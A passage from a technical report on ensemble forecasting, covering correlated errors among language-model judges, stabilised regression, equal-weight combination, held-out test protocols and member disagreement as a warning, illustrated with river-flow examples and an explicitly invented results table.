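This restates the earlier formula for correlated errors, since averaging $M$ members gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/M_{\text{eff}}$. However large $M$ is, $M_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used language models as judges to choose the better of two answers. Their main group had ten judges, from five small models with two prompts each. They also tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three models were right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

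Two other studies measured errors in numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers 568 forecasting questions answered by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities.

| Study | Answers combined | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent answers |
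|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but in every row the models are worth far fewer independent answers than their number suggests.

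Choosing models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared errors. In the Fermi study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, found that a judge from another family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. Mixing strong and weak models worked better for Hossain and colleagues. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models in the table reached 93.3% without the small models.

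Shared errors can also make a vote worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Adding more models would not necessarily fix this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error of an unlimited number of equally accurate models. In its formula, a normally distributed score determines whether each model errs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of any two models. If each model errs with probability $e$, the majority errs with probability

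$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $e = 0.2$, the majority's error approaches 3% for $\rho = 0.2$, 12% for $\rho = 0.5$ and 17% for $\rho = 0.8$. Only with independent errors would it fall to zero.

### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement is strong evidence only if the members rarely make the same mistake. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only 0.14% of the time.

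If a shared cause makes all three members wrong in 5% of cases, and independent errors bring each member's total error rate to 10%, a unanimous answer is wrong 5.8% of the time. That is about forty times as often as when all errors are independent. With ten members the figure rises to 8.3%, because independent errors prevent more of the correct unanimous votes while the shared cause still produces unanimous wrong ones.

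Shared failures are a greater danger after a shift. If the shared cause affects half of all cases in a new region and the other errors stay the same, a unanimous answer from three members is wrong 54% of the time. The members also agree more often, so a forecaster who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would become more confident as the predictions became unreliable.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked a language model the same question 50 times and measured how often its answers agreed but were wrong. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of the answers from gpt-4.1, an older model, agreed in about three quarters of cases. In those cases, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. This is an extreme case because repeated answers from one model have even more in common than the members of a seed ensemble.

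Different models can fail together much less often. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel was unanimous and wrong on only 2% to 3% of 198 science questions, and the paper argues that consensus between models is a useful check. But the genuine errors among these unanimous answers came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole, and no check based on agreement could have caught them.

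Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10 levels of CoinRun and found that the spread of the agents' estimates helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less over longer periods or with more training levels. On images, Abe and colleagues found that networks disagreed more on unfamiliar data, but only because each network was less certain there. At the same average level of uncertainty, the networks disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

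How well disagreement warns of errors also depends on what the models predict. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds that language models simulating people's responses share 58% of their error variance. Disagreement separated bad estimates from good ones with a score of 0.71 for absolute levels and 0.87 for contrasts, which compare two estimates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bias common to both estimates cancels in a contrast, so more of the remaining error differs between models and shows up as disagreement. For the same reason, disagreement among river models might warn better of errors in a predicted difference between two rivers than of errors in the predicted flow of either one.

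## How should the subsets, the combination rule and the test be chosen?

A forecaster has to choose the subsets and the combination rule before knowing which inputs will cause errors. The best guide is a test on regions, periods or sources left out of training, although it can only cover the kinds of shift in the existing data.

### Choosing the subsets

Random draws are a sensible default when nobody has a reason to distrust a particular input. Their weakness is that inputs that are only useful together may rarely land in the same subset. Suppose that there are 100 inputs and that the outcome depends on four of them jointly. A random subset of ten contains all four with probability

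$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97} \approx 0.00005$$

Zuin and Veloso (2025) calculate in *A 6 or a 9?* that subsets of up to ten inputs require about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of including all four at least once.

Grouping inputs by source or suspected failure takes more knowledge but far fewer models. A forecaster who distrusts the learned effect of slope can leave slope and its close substitutes out of some members, then check whether the remaining inputs predict slope accurately. If they do, those members can still pick up the false effect. Each member must also predict reasonably well without the missing inputs, or the average will lose accuracy, as it did in the sonar project that Dietterich describes.

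A more elaborate approach is to search for subsets that perform equally well. Zuin and Veloso build an ensemble from the Rashomon set, which is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. They train many decision trees on random subsets, keep those that perform about as well as the reference model, and measure how much each input contributes to each tree's predictions. They then group trees that rely on similar inputs and take one representative from each group. Finally, they add to each representative the inputs that most improve the ensemble without moving the tree into another group.

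Zuin and Veloso tested this on nine public datasets, sampling 100,000 trees for each. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On six datasets, between about 9% and 50% of the sampled trees were good enough to keep. The ensemble scored highest on three of these, but only by 0.001 to 0.023 over the best rival. On two other datasets, fewer than 0.5% of the trees qualified, and the ensemble did much worse than the best rival (0.746 against 0.852, and 0.632 against 0.801). They suggest that nearly all the inputs in those two datasets complement one another, in which case no small subset can do well.

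Models that are equally accurate on familiar data may not differ usefully on other data. Edelhertz and colleagues warn that an ensemble built from a Rashomon set, a set of models with near-optimal accuracy, can average near-identical predictions. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models in the set remain nearly optimal after a small shift in the inputs, but the theorem does not cover large shifts. A strict accuracy requirement can also exclude a model that would be valuable later. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Hendry and Clements in which a sudden change in level made a previously redundant model the best, while the model that had been best failed badly.

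### Stabilised regression

If the training data come from several known environments, such as regions or laboratories, a forecaster can check which relations held in all of them. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses this check to choose ensemble members.

1. Choose many subsets of the inputs and fit a regression to each, using data from all the training environments.
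2. For each subset, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. With linear models, one option is the Chow test, which compares the coefficients fitted in two environments.
3. Discard every subset for which the test finds a significant difference.
4. Among the remaining subsets, keep those whose prediction error is close to the lowest.
5. Average the surviving regressions with equal weights.

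An example adapted from theirs shows the effect. Suppose that rainfall $x_1$ affects a river's flow $y$, and that flow affects $x_2$, a satellite measurement of the river's width. The measurement also has an offset $c$ that differs between regions:

$$y = x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + c + \text{noise}$$

Rainfall and both noise terms have variance 1. The offset is +1 in one training region, −1 in the other and 10 in a new region.

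| Inputs to the regression | Same relation in both training regions? | Mean squared error, training regions | Mean squared error, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $x_1$ | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x_2$ | No | 1.00 | 25.75 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | No | 0.67 | 11.67 |
| Plain average of all four regressions | | 0.85 | 5.15 |

Someone choosing by accuracy in the training regions would pick the model with both inputs. Stabilised regression discards both models that use $x_2$ because their relations differ between regions, and the model with no inputs because it predicts poorly. This leaves only the rainfall model. In the new region, the plain average has less than half the error of the model with both inputs, but about five times the error of the rainfall model.

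More varied training regions would also have helped the full-input model by lowering its weight on $x_2$. Pfister and colleagues show that this weight is $1/(2+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the offset across the training regions. The weight is 1/3 in this example, where $v = 1$, and would be 1/10 if $v$ were 8.

Stabilised regression was tested on 1,000 simulated linear problems with ten candidate inputs, where the shifts in the test environments could be ten times as large as those in training. In 542 of the problems, all the useful inputs had stable relations to the outcome, and most methods did about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression predicted best, ahead of instrumental variables regression, which has the same goal but doesn't average over subsets. The simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, so they show only how well it works when those assumptions hold.

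The method needs observed outcomes from at least two environments that differ enough to expose the unstable relations. It also needs at least one subset whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere, including in the new environment. It therefore cannot help a forecaster who has data from only one region or who faces a change like the new reservoir rule. An unstable subset can also pass the test, because the test can easily miss a real difference when there is little data.

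Computation is another obstacle, since 15 inputs have 32,768 subsets. With more than about 15 inputs, Pfister and colleagues recommend discarding weak inputs first and then sampling subsets. They found that about 1,000 subsets were often enough. Fitting that many models is easy with linear regressions but takes a lot of computation with neural networks. They leave nonlinear models to future research, since it may be unclear how a nonlinear relation should extend beyond the training data.

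### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Stabilised regression gives the surviving models equal weights rather than weights based on past accuracy. Forecasters have repeatedly found that a simple average does better than more sophisticated weights, a surprising result that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* reports that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series.

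The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cost more than better weights would gain. With two members, let $w$ be the weight on the first and $w^*$ the best possible weight. The combined error is $e_2 + w(e_1 - e_2)$, so the mean squared error is a quadratic function of $w$:

$$\text{MSE}(w) = \text{MSE}(w^*) + (w - w^*)^2\, E\big[(e_1 - e_2)^2\big]$$

Equal weights raise the mean squared error above that of the best weights by $(0.5 - w^*)^2\, E[(e_1 - e_2)^2]$. Weights estimated from $n$ independent past errors raise it by about $\text{MSE}(w^*)/n$.

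Suppose that two members have mean squared errors of 1 and 1.2 and an error correlation of 0.8. Equal weights give a mean squared error of 0.988, while the best weights, with 0.72 on the better member, give 0.966. Better weights can therefore reduce the error by at most about 2%, and estimated weights beat equal weights on average only when they are fitted to more than about 43 past errors. With ten members, nine weights must be estimated instead of one, so estimation adds about nine times as much error.

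The number of independent errors can be much smaller than the total number of errors. A river forecaster may have thousands of daily errors, but weights for an unfamiliar region should be based on performance in held-out regions, and there may be only six or seven of those.

Researchers disagree about how much estimation error explains why estimated weights often do no better than equal ones. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the variability from fitting the members can be much larger than the effect of different weights, so two combinations of the same members perform differently only if their weights are very far apart. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a result by Elliott and Liao that, under realistic assumptions about the errors, the gains from the best weights can be small even if those weights are known and don't have to be estimated.

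In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most of the other methods, both in simulations and on real weather forecasts. The formula allows for this result when the best weights are far from equal and there are enough past errors to estimate them.

### Weights after a shift

Distribution shift is another reason for caution, because even perfectly estimated weights can fail in a new region, as in the earlier hedging example. *Forecast combinations* concludes that structural changes tend to harm sophisticated weighting more than simple averaging. One response is to update the weights over time, but that requires recent outcomes, which an ungauged region lacks.

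Liu and Vasnev simulated a related problem with corrections like the one they applied to the airline forecasts. These corrections help if errors tend to persist from one period to the next. When persistence suddenly fell, a correction estimated from past data raised the mean squared error by 21% compared with no correction, and by 35% in the first twelve periods. When persistence rose, the same method lowered the error by 38%. An adjustment fitted before a change can therefore lower or raise the error, and the forecaster may not know the direction of the change.

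Zuin and Veloso found a similar problem with learned combinations in hospitals. They trained models on 453 COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital to predict who would die, and tested them on 4,018 at another. They also trained models to diagnose Alzheimer's disease in a geriatrics department and tested them in a neurology department. The members had performed similarly on the training data but performed erratically on the new patients. In both cases, a simple vote beat every member, as well as a second model that had learned from the training data how to combine them. These are only two shifts, but they are real changes of setting, unlike the random noise and shuffled values in most of Zuin and Veloso's other drift tests.

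Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, as they were in the streamflow study by Li and colleagues. A forecaster should use other weights only if they do better in held-out groups.

### The median, the trimmed mean and comparable scales

A median is safer than a mean when a minority of members may make wild predictions and the goal is to keep the error below a threshold, because averaging can make the error cross that threshold more often. If five members predict 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40 millimetres of flow, the mean is 10.4, the median is 3, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 3.3.

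The same robustness is harmful when the unusual member is right. If only one model has snow data and a rapid thaw is coming, its prediction of 40 may be the only warning of a flood, and taking the median discards it. *Forecast combinations* cites studies in which the mean did better, others in which the median did, and one that found no significant difference, so a forecaster should choose the rule based on the likely kind of failure and then check it on held-out groups.

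The models' predictions must be on comparable scales before they are combined. For flows, this may only require converting units or undoing a logarithm. Probabilities must be calibrated, so that events a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose one model gives a flood a 99% chance and another gives it 20%, for an average of about 60%. If floods follow only 70% of the first model's 99% forecasts, calibration lowers its prediction to 70% and the average to 45%, so a warning system with a 50% threshold would no longer issue an alert.

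Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, averaged a standard classifier with a more robust one, such as one trained without spurious features. They calibrated both on familiar data only. Across eleven datasets with natural shifts, the average was accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Their analysis shows that the method depends on spurious features not becoming anticorrelated with the outcome after the shift. If they do, the standard model can be confidently wrong, and calibration on familiar data will not correct it.

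### A test protocol

A test of an input-subset ensemble should match its intended use and be strict enough to reveal failures.

1. Divide the data into whole regions, periods or sources, and hold out one group at a time. A model for new regions needs held-out regions, and a model for future years needs held-out later years.
2. Fix the failure threshold, the combination rule and the measures to report before seeing any results.
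3. Choose the subsets, penalties and number of members using the training groups alone.
4. Report the median score, the worst group's score, a low percentile such as the 5th, and the share of cases that fail.
5. Compare the ensemble with the four controls below.
6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups.

| Control | What it means if the ensemble does better |
|---|---|
| Seed ensemble with the same number of members | Varying the inputs helped, beyond the effect of averaging more models |
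| Regularised full-input model with the same computing budget | Tuning a single model's penalty was not enough to get the same gain |
| Member chosen in advance | Averaging was better than the choice a forecaster would have made |
| Best member in hindsight | Averaging was better than even a perfect choice of member |

Failing to beat the seed ensemble is worse than failing to beat the best member in hindsight, because a forecaster could use a seed ensemble instead and give every member all the inputs.

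Resampling should treat each region as a unit, because catchments in the same region tend to do well or badly together. If a region has 96 catchments and the ensemble's advantage over a control has a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, the formula for equivalent independent models shows that they provide about as much information as five independent catchments. Resampling seven regions means drawing seven at random with replacement, recalculating the difference between the ensemble and the control, and repeating this thousands of times. Any given region is missing from about 34% of these draws, so a gain that comes entirely from the Southwest would vanish in about a third of them. With so few regions, the resulting interval is only rough.

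When data have no natural groups, the test set can be chosen by distance from the centre of the data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained on the closest half of the cases and tested on the rest. This is a harder test than a random split, though it may not resemble any shift that happens in practice.

Another option is to create a shift in data with known outcomes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce an observed shift on labelled data to estimate how it affects a model. Their estimates were generally better when they treated changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline. For a river model, one test could add drier catchments to represent a population change, and another could add 6 units to a rainfall record to represent a pipeline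 fault.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) shows how to vary the severity of a shift. Its experiments on two text datasets range from no shift to a test set made up entirely of the class that the ensemble predicts worst. They compare the ensemble with each of its members and several simple combination rules, using paired significance tests over 20 random splits. But those splits reuse the same data, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent datasets would. The paper also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. If 20 independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

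### Disagreement as a warning

Once the ensemble is in use, disagreement among its members can serve as a warning. Monitoring the inputs alone is less informative, because a detector that reacts to every change in them would raise false alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a feature that is pure noise. A shift in that feature changes the data but should not make a model less accurate.

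Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, estimate disagreement from a single trained model. They look for small changes to the model's weights that barely affect its training error, and measure how much such changes would alter a new prediction. In the earlier example with two rainfall records, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount barely affects the training error because the records agree. The score for a new case is then

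$$\frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If only the second record reads 6 units too high, the score is about 4.2, which is a clear warning. If both read 6 units too high, the score is zero even though the prediction is wrong.

On four tabular datasets, the scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.87 with the actual spread of predictions from 20 networks trained with different seeds. But that spread is an imperfect sign of unsupported predictions. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The networks disagreed widely beyond the ends of the data but much less inside the gap, where they also had no data to support their predictions.

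Ross and colleagues found that ensemble members can make different predictions on the training data and still agree elsewhere. They therefore trained networks so that the small input change that most increases one network's output barely changes the others' outputs. Models that share no inputs meet this condition automatically. In the test on outlying cases, a seed ensemble had an AUROC of 0.87 on one dataset and 0.92 on another, while their method reached 0.96 on both. On the other three datasets, the gain was at most 0.01.

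Newer work uses disagreement to monitor deployed models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse, but the method relies on assumptions about the kind of shift. In Zuin and Veloso's hospital tests, accuracy was close to 100% when the members agreed and close to chance when they were evenly split.

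Zuin and Veloso's study of Brazilian electricity demand shows a limit to what disagreement between members can reveal. The members predicted demand from weather and dates. The relative spread of their predictions rose from 0.04 in 2019 to 0.14 in May 2020. From April to June 2020, actual demand averaged about 9% below the predictions because of the pandemic. Zuin and Veloso attribute the wider spread to unusual weather. The members had no information about lockdowns, so their disagreement could not have reflected the fall in demand.

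A forecaster should choose the alarm level using held-out groups, and report what share of failures and what share of good predictions it flags.

### A worked example

The results below are invented. They cover 700 rivers, 100 in each of seven held-out regions, with failure defined beforehand as an NSE below zero. The "best member in hindsight" is the most accurate member in each region.

| Prediction | Median NSE | 5th percentile | Median in the worst region | Failures |
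|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-subset ensemble, 18 networks | 0.60 | −0.42 | 0.21 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Seed ensemble, 18 networks | 0.57 | −0.40 | 0.22 | 62 (8.9%) |
| Regularised full-input model | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.23 | 61 (8.7%) |
| Member chosen in advance | 0.54 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 64 (9.1%) |
| Best member in hindsight | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 57 (8.1%) |

The input-subset ensemble has the highest median, 0.03 above the seed ensemble. If resampling whole regions gives a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.05 for that difference, varying the inputs probably improved predictions for a typical river.

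The ensemble did not improve the lower tail. It has one more failure than the seed ensemble, and its 5th percentile and worst region are slightly worse. If the interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −2 to +2 percentage points, the test cannot rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. The ensemble might still be a reasonable choice for estimating typical flows, but these results give no evidence that it prevents failed flood warnings.
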